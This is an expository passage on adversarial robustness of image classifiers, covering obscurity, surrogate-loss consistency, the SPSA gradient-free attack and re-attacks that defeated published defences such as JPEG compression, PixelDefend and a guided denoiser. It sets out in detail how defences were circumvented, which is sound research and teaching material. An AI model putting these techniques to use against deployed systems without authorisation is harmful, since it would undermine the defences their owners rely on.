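Neither obscurity nor adversarial risk can be computed for most models, but Uesato and colleagues argue that obscurity is much easier to reason about in advance. Instead of asking whether a model has adversarial examples, they ask whether an evaluation would find them if they existed. PGD clearly would not when the score is rounded, and we can tell this without running an experiment or knowing how many adversarial examples exist.

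They then ask whether the attack's objective converges to the true one. A transfer attack's objective often does not, because the attack maximises the loss of a source model. Even with unlimited computing power, it would find only the inputs most harmful to that source. This can happen even when the source shares parameters with the target. If a defence cleans each image before passing it to an existing network, an attack on the bare network may find changes that the cleaning removes and miss others that would survive it.

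A transfer attack passes the test when the source and target models are guaranteed to be similar. For example, the unrounded linear score is an excellent source model for attacking the rounded one, because the two never differ by more than 0.0005.

They also ask whether a search can make steady progress on the true objective. Following Goodfellow and colleagues, they argue that gradients can find adversarial examples for largely the same reasons that gradients can train networks. Whatever makes a network hard to train, such as vanishing gradients or discrete operations, should therefore also make it hard to attack. On this view, a smooth and easily searched loss is an advantage in a defence, because evaluators can find the failures that exist.

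An evaluation needs an attack whose objective is both correct and easy to optimize. Running PGD directly on the rounded score uses the correct objective, but that objective is hard to optimize. A transfer attack avoids this difficulty by attacking an unrelated network instead, but it then optimizes the wrong objective.

Uesato and colleagues tested their predictions on several defences they expected to be obscured and on adversarial training, which they did not expect to be. The predictions held in each case. This is modest evidence for the method, because they picked the defences as illustrations and because one more attack failing on the adversarially trained network does not show that its obscurity is low.

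### Transparent models

Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if it has low obscurity to some computationally efficient attack. Transparency in this sense means that a program can find the model's failures with little computation, whether or not a person can follow the model's reasoning.

A transparent model need not be robust. The ordinary network with 1.25% accuracy under PGD is transparent, and PGD alone establishes this because it makes the network fail on nearly every input. For a model that keeps high accuracy, failed attacks cannot establish transparency. That requires an upper bound on the true adversarial risk, such as one from a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction.

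Transparent models are desirable mainly because nobody can measure adversarial risk without them. If a model is obscured, a high score could reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. The system's owner also needs to know before deployment whether it can fail catastrophically, and with an obscured model may find out only when the system is in use.

A component added to block gradients would also make it harder to use adversarial training, one of the few methods that seemed to reduce the true risk. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for harmful changes to the training images, so each search must be fast. Uesato and colleagues point out that gradient-free optimisers are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones, so the adversarial training of their time would not have been viable on non-differentiable models.

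### A surrogate loss for the attacker

An attack stands in for the true maximum. Most attacks and training procedures make a second substitution by optimising a smooth surrogate loss instead of the error count, because the error count has no useful gradient. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this second substitution is sound for training but not for attacks.

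Their argument depends on cross-entropy, suitably scaled, being an upper bound on the error count. Training that pushes the cross-entropy down to nearly zero must therefore push the errors down too. But an attacker who raises the cross-entropy may not cause any errors, because the bound can rise while the error count stays at zero.

Suppose an attack on a ten-class model can reach either of two changed images:

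| | True class | Highest other class | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | Right |
| Image 2 | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects image 1 and fails, although image 2 is an adversarial example. The failure comes from the objective, since the search maximised it correctly. This table adapts an example from Robey and colleagues, who show that the loss of the harmless image can grow without limit as the number of classes increases.

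If the true class has more than half the probability, the model is right. If it has less than 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have more, and the model is wrong. A cross-entropy loss can therefore be misleading about whether the model is right only between ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes, both limits are ln 2, so the range is empty.

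The margin loss avoids this problem. Robey and colleagues suggest running one search for each wrong class j, maximising m(x′)_j − m(x′)_y, and keeping the highest value found. They prove that if the true maximum is positive, the changed input is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists within the budget. Maximising the margin is therefore equivalent to maximising the error count, and a gradient can usually guide the search. But the search must still find the true maximum. For example, PGD makes no progress on the rounded linear score, even though that score is a margin.

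Robey and colleagues report that their attack matched AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, on the strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers then available. Networks trained with their attack were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, and they avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training. Correcting the flaw in cross-entropy seems to have done more to simplify attacks and stabilise training than to make networks more robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the conclusion that attacker and defender need different objectives.

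### Consistency: when the surrogate loss is safe for training

An upper bound guarantees few errors only if training can bring the surrogate loss close to zero. When some errors are unavoidable, it matters whether the models with the lowest surrogate loss also make the fewest errors. A loss is consistent for a data distribution if, whenever a sequence of models brings the surrogate risk towards its minimum, the error rate also approaches its own minimum. A loss is adversarially consistent if the same holds when both quantities are computed under the worst change to each input.

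In ordinary classification with two classes, most convex losses are consistent. A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. One example is the hinge loss, max(1 − y × score, 0), where the label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of the score gives the predicted class.

No convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution, as *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves. A counterexample from this line of work is simple enough to check by hand. Inputs lie on a line between −ε and ε, and a coin toss decides each label. A classifier that always answers "+" has an adversarial error of 50%, which is the best possible. Now take a classifier whose score is 0.01 everywhere except at exactly 0, where it is −0.01:

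- If the label is "+", the attacker moves the input to 0, which is always within the budget, and the model answers "−".
- If the label is "−", the attacker leaves the input where it is, or nudges it off 0, and the model answers "+".

The adversarial error is 100%, but the worst hinge loss on every input is only 1.01, and the lowest average any classifier can achieve is 1.00. Replacing 0.01 with smaller and smaller numbers brings the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the error stays at 100%. The hinge loss barely changes when a score moves from just above zero to just below it, and the attacker needs only that small change in score.

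Some non-convex losses pass the test. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for any wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the score of a correct answer rises from 0 to ρ. In the example, it gives the trick classifier a risk of 1 and a confident constant answer a risk of 0.5, so minimising it rules out the trick classifier. However, its slope is zero for every input the model gets wrong, so gradient descent gets no direction from those inputs.

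### Guarantees for restricted model classes

These results assume the trainer can choose any classifier, but in practice the choice is limited to some class of models. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) had already shown that, for linear models, no convex loss satisfies a related condition called calibration, which requires the two objectives to agree at each input separately. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extended the negative result to networks with one layer. It also proved that calibration is not enough for consistency, and that without assumptions about the distribution no continuous loss is consistent in its setting. This does not contradict the positive result for the ρ-margin loss, because that result allows every classifier.

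In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) looks for a bound on how far a model's adversarial error can be from the best in its class, given how far its surrogate risk is from the best. Such a bound would be more useful than consistency. For linear models and networks with one hidden layer, convex losses allow only bounds of 1/2 or more. A bound that large does not rule out an adversarial error 50 percentage points above the best in the class, even for a model that minimises the surrogate risk perfectly. The same is true of the sigmoid loss, which is not convex. Zhong concludes that the losses in common use get no useful guarantee of this kind.

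The ρ-margin loss does have such a bound. The hinge and sigmoid losses also have one if the labels are not too noisy, so that at every input the probability of the more likely label exceeds 1/2 by at least some fixed amount. These bounds include an extra term that depends on the distribution and the model class, and they guarantee little when that term is large.

### Guarantees for particular distributions

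The counterexample with coin-toss labels is extreme, and a loss that fails on it may work well on ordinary data. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) showed that if the distribution has a density, so that no single point has positive probability, a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is adversarially consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique. Two best classifiers count as the same here if every classifier between them is equally good.

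For two bell curves of equal width, the best robust classifier is unique only if ε is less than half the distance between their means. Otherwise, the attacker can shift the two classes until they coincide, and no classifier does better than a constant answer. In this example, consistency fails only where robustness is impossible. For two bell curves with the same mean and different widths, consistency holds at every ε.

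The condition does not hold for all smooth distributions. Frank cites one for which the best ordinary classifier is unique but, at any positive budget, the best robust classifier is not. We don't yet know in general which distributions satisfy it, and nobody has a general way to check it in more than one dimension, let alone in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

Consistency describes what happens in the limit, but training stops before it gets there. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, therefore bounds the rate. In the best cases the bound is linear:

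excess adversarial error ≤ K × excess surrogate risk

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest achievable value. If the two classes are more than 2ε apart, K is 1/φ(0), with φ(0) the loss at a score of zero. For the hinge loss this is 1, so a classifier within 0.02 of the minimum surrogate risk has an adversarial error of at most 2%.

If the classes overlap, K depends on how uncertain the labels are after the attacker moves the inputs in the most harmful way. When the more probable label still has a probability of at least 75% everywhere, Frank's formula gives a K of about 5.2 for the hinge loss. K grows without limit as that minimum approaches 50%. For other distributions where consistency holds, Frank proves a weaker bound whose form depends on the distribution. For the two equal bell curves, this bound gets worse as the budget approaches half the distance between the means, and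 then fails.

All of Frank's results concern two classes and a trainer who can choose any function as the classifier. They also assume that the attacker finds the worst change to every input. They therefore help justify training with a surrogate loss, but they do not cover the errors from using PGD instead of the true maximum.

### Obscurity as protection

The discussion so far has treated obscurity as a source of measurement error. Someone running a real service might see it as a benefit, since attackers cannot use an adversarial example they cannot find. Uesato and colleagues accept that defences have made real progress against attackers without access to the model. The winning entry in one defence competition withstood more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they faced, even though it was not robust at all against an attacker with full access.

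Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, defend this position directly. They call white-box assumptions "frequently unrealistic" for models that users reach only over a network. Their defence leaves the classifier as it is and alters the probabilities it returns. It keeps the top class the same and chooses the other changes so that the slope an attacker infers from the outputs points away from the true one. They allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image and measured its success on CIFAR-10:

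| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Square, limit on total squared change | 87.76% | 4.15% |
| Square, limit on each pixel | 99.38% | 30.71% |
| BruSLe, limit on the number of pixels | 79.78% | 38.59% |

The defence preserves the predicted label for every input, so it removes no adversarial examples. The adversarial risk is unchanged, and the whole improvement is obscurity. An attacker who uses only the predicted labels, or who transfers adversarial examples from another model, would be unaffected. The protection is also uneven, since in the middle row the attacks succeeded on nearly a third of the images with only 11 queries on average.

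Attackers can also adapt. Javeri and colleagues tested AAA, an earlier defence of the same kind, on several networks. On one, the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16, the standard versions of Square succeeded on at most 26.74% of images, while a version modified to counter such defences succeeded on 40.53%.

Carlini and colleagues reject secrecy about how a defence works, but they allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and attackers should not be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each query meet both conditions. A trained network's weights are a poor choice of secret because replacing them requires retraining. The attack on MetaMind's classifier also showed that a substitute trained on a model's outputs can stand in for the original.

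Relying on an attacker's limited computing power is an even weaker defence. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a model more robust. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Cryptography also relies on limited computing power, but breaking it would take an astronomical amount. None of the defences discussed here comes with evidence of a comparable margin.

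Much of the dispute can be resolved by specifying what a defence is meant to resist. If a service is meant to resist attackers who see only scores and have 1,000 queries, it should be tested with attacks within those limits, and it can legitimately rely on obscurity. If a paper claims white-box robustness, a single successful white-box attack refutes the claim, however hard the model is to attack without access to its internals. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under the conditions set in its own paper.

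Obscurity gives no protection when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that many researchers study worst-case changes to learn how a system might fail under unforeseen random conditions. Random disturbances do not involve a search for adversarial examples, so making the search harder does not make a random disturbance less likely to produce one.

When obscurity does protect a network, it matters whether the owner can still see the network's weaknesses. The owner can switch off Javeri and colleagues' defence and measure those weaknesses by running PGD on the bare network. A defence that builds the obscurity into the network itself hides them from the owner as well.

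## Gradient-free attacks on published defences

A gradient-free attack requires only feeding images to a model and reading its logits, so an evaluator can still use one when a defence makes the model's gradients useless. Uesato and colleagues built such an attack from simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimisation method from 1992, and re-tested five published defences. All five did far worse than in earlier tests, although only two required a gradient-free attack.

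### How SPSA estimates a slope

The simplest way to estimate a slope without derivatives is to raise one pixel value a little, lower it a little and compare the two losses. This takes two evaluations of the model per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. SPSA moves all the pixel values at once, so each estimate takes only two evaluations, however many variables there are. Spall, who invented the method, calls this its essential feature.

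Let J be the margin loss, which the attack tries to push below zero, and xₜ the image after t iterations. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw n random sign vectors v₁, …, vₙ. Each has one entry per pixel value, and a coin toss sets the entry to +1 or −1.
2. For each vector, evaluate the loss on opposite sides of the current image, at xₜ + δvᵢ and xₜ − δvᵢ, where δ is a small fixed distance.
3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2δ and multiply by vᵢ. This gives a rough estimate of every slope.
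4. Average the n estimates and take a step of size α in the opposite direction.
5. Project the result back into the allowed range, as PGD does.

In symbols:

gᵢ = vᵢ · [ J(xₜ + δvᵢ) − J(xₜ − δvᵢ) ] / 2δ

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n )

These formulas correct two slips in the algorithm that Uesato and colleagues printed. The printed version leaves the subscript t off the second x, so the two evaluations appear to be centred on different images. Its projection also minimises the distance from the stepped image to the original one, which is the same whichever allowed point the attack picks. The attack should pick the allowed point closest to the stepped image.

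An image with only two pixel values shows why the averaging works. Suppose the loss rises by 3 per unit of the first value and falls by 1 per unit of the second. For v = (+1, +1), the two effects partly cancel, and the estimate is (2, 2). For v = (+1, −1), they add up, and the estimate is (4, −4). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient, (3, −1).

With thousands of pixel values, the same cancellation takes many more vectors. In a single estimate, the combined effect of the other values is much larger than the effect of any one. But the others raise the estimate as often as they lower it, so their influence shrinks as n grows.

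### A slope where the derivative is zero

PGD fails on the linear score from the previous section, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, once the classifier rounds the score to the nearest 0.001. SPSA can still find a useful direction, because the two scores it compares usually differ by several rounding steps.

Take a picture with a score of 0.5 and a δ of 0.01. Suppose a random sign vector matches the signs of 1,564 weights and opposes the other 1,508, which is a typical imbalance. Moving along the vector raises the unrounded score by 56 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0056, and the classifier returns 0.506. Moving the opposite way gives 0.494. The slope estimate is

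(0.506 − 0.494) / 0.02 = 0.6

with a plus sign for each pixel value the vector raised and a minus sign for each one it lowered. The slopes of the unrounded score are only ±0.01, so this estimate is 60 times too large, and its sign is right for barely 51% of the pixel values.

Averaging 8,192 such estimates gets about 95% of the signs right. If the attack then moves every value by the full budget of 8/255 according to those signs, the score falls by about 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the worst possible change. This puts the score well below zero, and the classifier errs. For this picture, an attacker needs only about 76% of the signs to be right, which would take roughly 1,500 vectors.

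If δ were 0.0001, the score would typically change by about 0.00006, and both evaluations would usually round to the same number. If δ were very large, we could learn little about the slope near the image from the two losses, because a real network's loss can rise and fall several times between the two points.

Uesato and colleagues also cite a 2001 theorem by Maryak and Chin that SPSA's randomness lets it reach the global minimum under certain conditions. The theorem suggests that SPSA may escape some local minima that would trap PGD. But attacks on image classifiers do not meet those conditions exactly, so it does not guarantee that an attack finds the worst change.

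### The cost of an attack

In their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and the batch size n to 8,192, and allowed at most 100 iterations. If each of the 8,192 vectors takes two evaluations, as in the printed algorithm, an attack on one image can need up to

100 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,638,400

evaluations of the model. The real limit may have been half that. In the documentation of the released code, CleverHans' *attacks module*, the batch size counts the images evaluated per update rather than the sign vectors, which would give 819,200. Many attacks also finished much sooner. Uesato and colleagues stopped once the margin loss fell below −5, which often took fewer than ten iterations.

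PGD with 100 steps needs only 100 gradients, each of which takes a few times as much computation as one evaluation. SPSA at these settings can therefore take thousands of times more computation than PGD. An attacker who has to query someone else's service could rarely make that many queries, and later gradient-free methods such as Square Attack work with far fewer. Uesato and colleagues were testing models they could run themselves, so they chose settings that use more queries to find adversarial examples reliably.

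The attack used Adam, an optimiser that divides each pixel's step by the recent size of its slope estimates, instead of a fixed step size. In a GitHub issue, *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly*, a programmer reported that the released code computed slopes 100 times too small. Adam's steps do not depend on the overall scale of the slopes, so the attack still moved the pixels as intended.

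### Batch size and rival methods

Before settling on SPSA, Uesato and colleagues compared it with two other gradient-free methods. One was natural evolution strategies, which *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) had turned into an attack. It tries to improve the average loss over random points around the image, and uses the losses at those points to estimate the slope of that average. It draws its random directions from a bell curve, whereas SPSA uses coin tosses. A later version, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), feeds the estimated slopes into PGD in place of the true ones.

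The other method was coordinate-wise search. Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated slopes for individual pixel values and updated those values separately.

Uesato and colleagues ran all three on 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 2. The target was an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with a clean accuracy of 75%. Each attack had up to 300 iterations, and the batch size set the number of slope estimates per iteration. The network kept these accuracies:

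| Batch size | SPSA | Natural evolution strategies | Coordinate-wise search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The original caption describes these figures as attack success rates, but they are accuracies, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

The results of SPSA and natural evolution strategies never differ by more than one photograph. This is unsurprising, since both methods compare losses along random directions and average the results. Uesato and colleagues therefore consider the choice of gradient-free optimiser relatively unimportant.

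Coordinate-wise search did much worse, mainly because photographs have so many pixel values. A common input size for ImageNet classifiers is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. At a batch size of 256, 300 iterations can test 76,800 values once each, about half of the image. The random methods get a little information about every value at each iteration, and this adds up to a harmful change. However, the comparison puts ZOO at a disadvantage, because Uesato and colleagues left out the techniques that had made ImageNet manageable for it, such as searching in fewer dimensions and sampling the most important pixels more often.

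The table also shows that a gradient-free attack can be weak. With a batch of 256, SPSA leaves an undefended network with 29% accuracy, while larger batches reduce its accuracy on the same photographs to 0%. A researcher who used only the batch of 256 would report robustness that does not exist. Attacks on smaller images need much less computation. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, all three methods reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 94.5% to 0% within 32,768 evaluations per image, and SPSA reduced it to below 5% after 2,048.

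### Testing the whole system

Uesato and colleagues then compared two attacks on each defence. They first reproduced an attack of the kind used in the original evaluation, and then ran one that targeted the complete system, including the defence. Both attacks had the same budget, so any further loss of accuracy under the new one is obscurity to the old one. Four of the defences try to classify adversarial images correctly:

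| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | New attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | SPSA | About 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | PGD through denoiser and classifier | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | Gradients averaged over the randomness | About 1% |

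The remaining defence is a detector, which flags suspicious images instead of classifying them. It caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial images but none of those made by PGD with a changed objective.

Of the five defences, only JPEG compression and PixelDefend required SPSA, a gradient-free attack. Uesato and colleagues therefore overstate the role of gradient-free techniques when their abstract credits them with reducing the accuracy of several defences to near zero. Gradients were available for the other three defences, but earlier evaluations had used gradients of the wrong model or the wrong objective.

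Each test used 1,000 randomly chosen images, except the test of PixelDefend, which used 100 because that defence takes so much compute to run. If a model fails on all 1,000 images, its accuracy under that attack on the whole distribution is probably below about 0.3%.

Uesato and colleagues chose defences they already suspected, so their tests cannot show how common obscurity is among published defences. They did try to use the strongest defence of each type, including the two best entries in a competition. Against adversarial training, SPSA found almost nothing that PGD had missed.

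### JPEG compression

JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, which can erase small changes, including an attacker's. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 out of 100, alongside four other transformations that clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it.

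Guo and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network's architecture and weights but did not know that the defender transformed the images. They argued that the best transformations are random and non-differentiable, because these hinder even an attacker who knows about them. They considered a median filter a weak defence, for example, because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the undefended network and passed the resulting images through JPEG compression. The network classified 15% of them correctly, compared with 0% without compression. This is a transfer attack, since it never takes the compression into account. When they ran SPSA on the compression and the network together, accuracy fell to 0%. The 15% accuracy was therefore due entirely to obscurity. Compression hides adversarial examples from PGD just as rounding the linear score does.

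JPEG compression was an easy target. Guo and colleagues had already called it a weak defence, after attackers with access to networks trained on compressed images did well against it. They preferred two random methods. Total variance minimisation rebuilds the image from a random selection of its pixels, and image quilting replaces each patch with a similar one from a database of clean photographs. Uesato and colleagues maintain that their reasoning also applies to these methods, but the JPEG result does not test this because JPEG compression involves no randomness. SPSA's success against it shows only that a missing derivative is not enough protection.

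### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, built a defence on the hypothesis that adversarial images are improbable ones. They used a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, row by row. Multiplying its predictions gives a probability for the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelDefend goes through the image in the same order. It replaces each value with the one within 16 levels that has the highest predicted probability, given the values already set. An ordinary classifier then labels the purified image. Song and colleagues reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of five attacks, with a budget of 8. An undefended network scored 0%, the same network with PixelDefend 46%, and a version combining PixelDefend with adversarial training 70%.

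Song and colleagues also tried to attack the complete system by rewriting the purification as one very deep differentiable network and running a repeated gradient-sign attack through it. The attack took about ten hours for 100 images, but the gradients vanished, so it returned the images unchanged. They counted this as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find, although they invited others to try. But PGD fails in the same way on the rounded score, which does have adversarial examples.

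Uesato and colleagues attacked the complete system with SPSA, which does not need backpropagation through the purification step, and reduced its accuracy from 75% to about 10%.

Purification makes this attack very slow. The original PixelDefend processed 3.6 images per second on one graphics card, so 1.6 million evaluations would take more than five days for a single image. Uesato and colleagues therefore attacked their own version, which uses gradients to raise the probability of all the pixel values together. Song and colleagues had found that gradient methods usually made images less probable. Uesato and colleagues got gradient methods to work by treating pixel values as continuous instead of as 256 separate options.

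The exact figures are uncertain. With only 100 images, an accuracy of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The new version also scored 75% under the transferred attack, far above the 46% that Song and colleagues reported for an ordinary network with PixelDefend, so much of the 65-point drop could depend on the reimplementation. The reimplementation probably doesn't explain the low final accuracy, since Athalye and colleagues reached 9% at nearly the same budget with a different attack. Uesato and colleagues add that a longer search using more computation might find more adversarial examples.

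### The PixelCNN detector

Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN to detect adversarial images. They ranked an image's probability against those of the training images and treated an unusually low rank as a sign that the image was adversarial. They believed this would work "regardless of attack types and targeted models", because they expected adversarial images in general to be improbable.

Uesato and colleagues tested a simple version with a fixed threshold. They measured improbability in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's probability divided by its number of pixel values:

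bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072

CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.02 on this scale. The detector flagged anything above 4.68, a score that makes an image about 2⁵¹⁰⁰ times less probable than an average test image. This threshold wrongly flagged 1% of natural images and caught 99.7% of the adversarial images that PGD made with a budget of 8.

That version of PGD ignored the detector. Uesato and colleagues then gave it a new objective:

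minimise J(x) + λ · ℓ(x)

Here ℓ(x) is the negative logarithm of the probability the PixelCNN assigns to the image, and λ is the weight on ℓ(x). Lowering J makes the classifier err, and lowering ℓ raises the image's probability. Both terms have usable gradients, so PGD needed no other modification. It found adversarial images with higher PixelCNN probabilities than the originals, and the detector caught none of them.

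Song and colleagues had themselves noted in their conclusion that the PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower an image's probability, but not changes that raise it. Their test ranks images by the same probability, so it has the same weakness as the fixed threshold. Also flagging unusually probable images would not obviously help, since an attacker could aim for the normal range.

The detector's original success was real evidence about existing attacks. PGD tends to produce improbable images when its objective does not penalise them. Song and colleagues treated improbability as a property of adversarial images in general, but changing the objective shows that it is not.

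### The high-level guided denoiser

A denoiser is a network that tries to remove an attacker's changes from an image before classification. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found that training a denoiser to restore the original pixels worked badly. The denoiser removed much of the noise, but the classifier amplified what remained from layer to layer. At an attack budget of 4, accuracy was 20.0% with this denoiser and 14.5% with no defence.

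They therefore trained the denoiser on the classifier's outputs instead. One version minimises the difference between the logits for the denoised image and those for the clean image. The denoised image can contain more pixel noise than the adversarial image did, because the denoiser adds changes that push the classifier back towards the right answer. This version had 75.2% accuracy at a budget of 4 and 69.2% at a budget of 16, against a clean accuracy of 76.2%.

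Liao and colleagues called the attacks in this test white-box because these used the classifier's gradients. But the attacks used the classifier without its denoiser, and the researchers conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word under Carlini and Wagner's definition. They also argued that defences against black-box attacks matter more in practice, and their method did very well by that standard. An entry with four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, won a 2017 competition against 106 other teams, scoring 0.953 out of 1 across 156 submitted attacks.

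Uesato and colleagues reproduced the transfer attack at a budget of 2 and measured 75% accuracy. Because the denoiser is a differentiable network, they could run PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single model, which reduced accuracy to 0%. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) attacked the same defence again, using the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released.

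This case has the largest obscurity of the five and the simplest remedy. The denoiser does not block gradients, so the model is obscured to the transfer attack but not to PGD. Uesato and colleagues point out a precedent from 2014, when Gu and Rigazio put a similar cleaning network in front of an MNIST classifier. It helped against an attacker who did not know about it, but the combined system was more vulnerable to a white-box attacker than the classifier was alone.

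### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence meant to stop an attacker from knowing which model to attack. The defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. An adversarial change that works for one combination often fails for another, even if the picture's position differs by only one pixel.

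Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the randomness. They wrote that the strongest attack would have to fool all the combinations at once, which they called "computationally impossible", so they used 21 fixed combinations instead, with five sizes and up to five positions for each. The strongest of their iterative attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on these 21 versions to 0.6%. When the defence drew new combinations at random, its accuracy on the same adversarial images was 62.9%, because the attack had overfitted to the 21 versions.

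The attacker does not need to examine all 12,528 combinations. Uesato and colleagues made the average loss over the randomness the objective:

minimise E over r of [ J(x, r) ]

where r stands for one random combination. At each step they drew a new r, computed the gradient for that combination and moved the image a little. A single gradient of this kind is noisy but correct on average, which is also why SPSA can work with rough slope estimates. Programs that train neural networks rely on the same principle when they compute each step from a few random images instead of the whole training set. The image never settles on the weaknesses of a fixed few combinations, because the combinations keep changing.

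In their own test of the 21-combination attack, Uesato and colleagues measured an accuracy of 36%. Xie and colleagues had reported higher figures for their iterative attacks, partly because they tested only images that all their networks had classified correctly. The new attack reduced accuracy to about 1%, so a standard method can find changes that fool nearly all the combinations at once.

This result concerns randomisation used on its own. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers' report on the 2017 competition, describes the second-placed entry, which combined randomisation with an adversarially trained network and averaged its predictions over 30 random combinations per image. This entry scored 0.924, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773. Uesato and colleagues tested each idea separately because, they argued, combining defences does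 not remove the gap between measured and true robustness. The combined entry may keep whatever robustness adversarial training gave it. But the attacks' designers did not know which defence they faced, so the entry's higher score is no evidence that randomisation adds robustness against an attacker who does.

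## Other studies that re-attacked published defences

Unlike Uesato and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues did not choose individual targets, so their study is better evidence of how common obscured defences are. They tested every ICLR 2018 defence that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, plus one method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not proposed as a defence. Seven of these nine relied on unusable gradients, but the sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share among such defences could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

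### Three causes and three remedies

Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and used a different remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because one step of the computation has no useful derivative. Rounding the linear score to the nearest 0.001 has this effect. To compute a gradient, a program runs the model forwards to get its output, then works backwards from the loss through each layer. Athalye and colleagues attack these defences with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which leaves the forward pass unchanged and replaces the layer that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only.

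The unrounded score is the obvious stand-in for the rounded score. The forward pass still returns the rounded value, but the backward pass gives slopes of +0.01 and −0.01. PGD can then move every pixel value in the harmful direction, and measured robust accuracy falls from 95% to the true 35%.

Many defences clean an image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f. Since cleaning changes most images only slightly, g(x) is close to x, and the attack can treat the slope of g as 1:

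∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

At each step, the attacker cleans the current image, computes the bare classifier's gradient at the cleaned version and uses it to change the uncleaned one. The forward pass has to use the real cleaning step, g. If the attacker replaces g with the identity on both passes, the attack becomes a transfer attack from the bare classifier. Athalye and colleagues found this completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

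Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation, averages the gradient over those choices, as Uesato and colleagues did for random resizing. Athalye and colleagues also used this method on stochastic activation pruning, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at every step of an iterative attack and fixed a division by numbers close to zero, which reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of about 4 and to 0% at a budget of 8.

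Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop g on every image. The attacker can avoid differentiating the loop by changing variables. This requires a function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attacker then searches over z instead of over images. Suppose an input has two values and the defence replaces both with their average. An input of the form (z, z) passes through unchanged, so the attacker can search over z without differentiating the averaging step. The search must still keep h(z) close to the original image.

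### Results for the nine defences

| Defence | What hinders the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | A step without a derivative | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Steps without derivatives, some also random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (the detector) | A nearest-neighbour search | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
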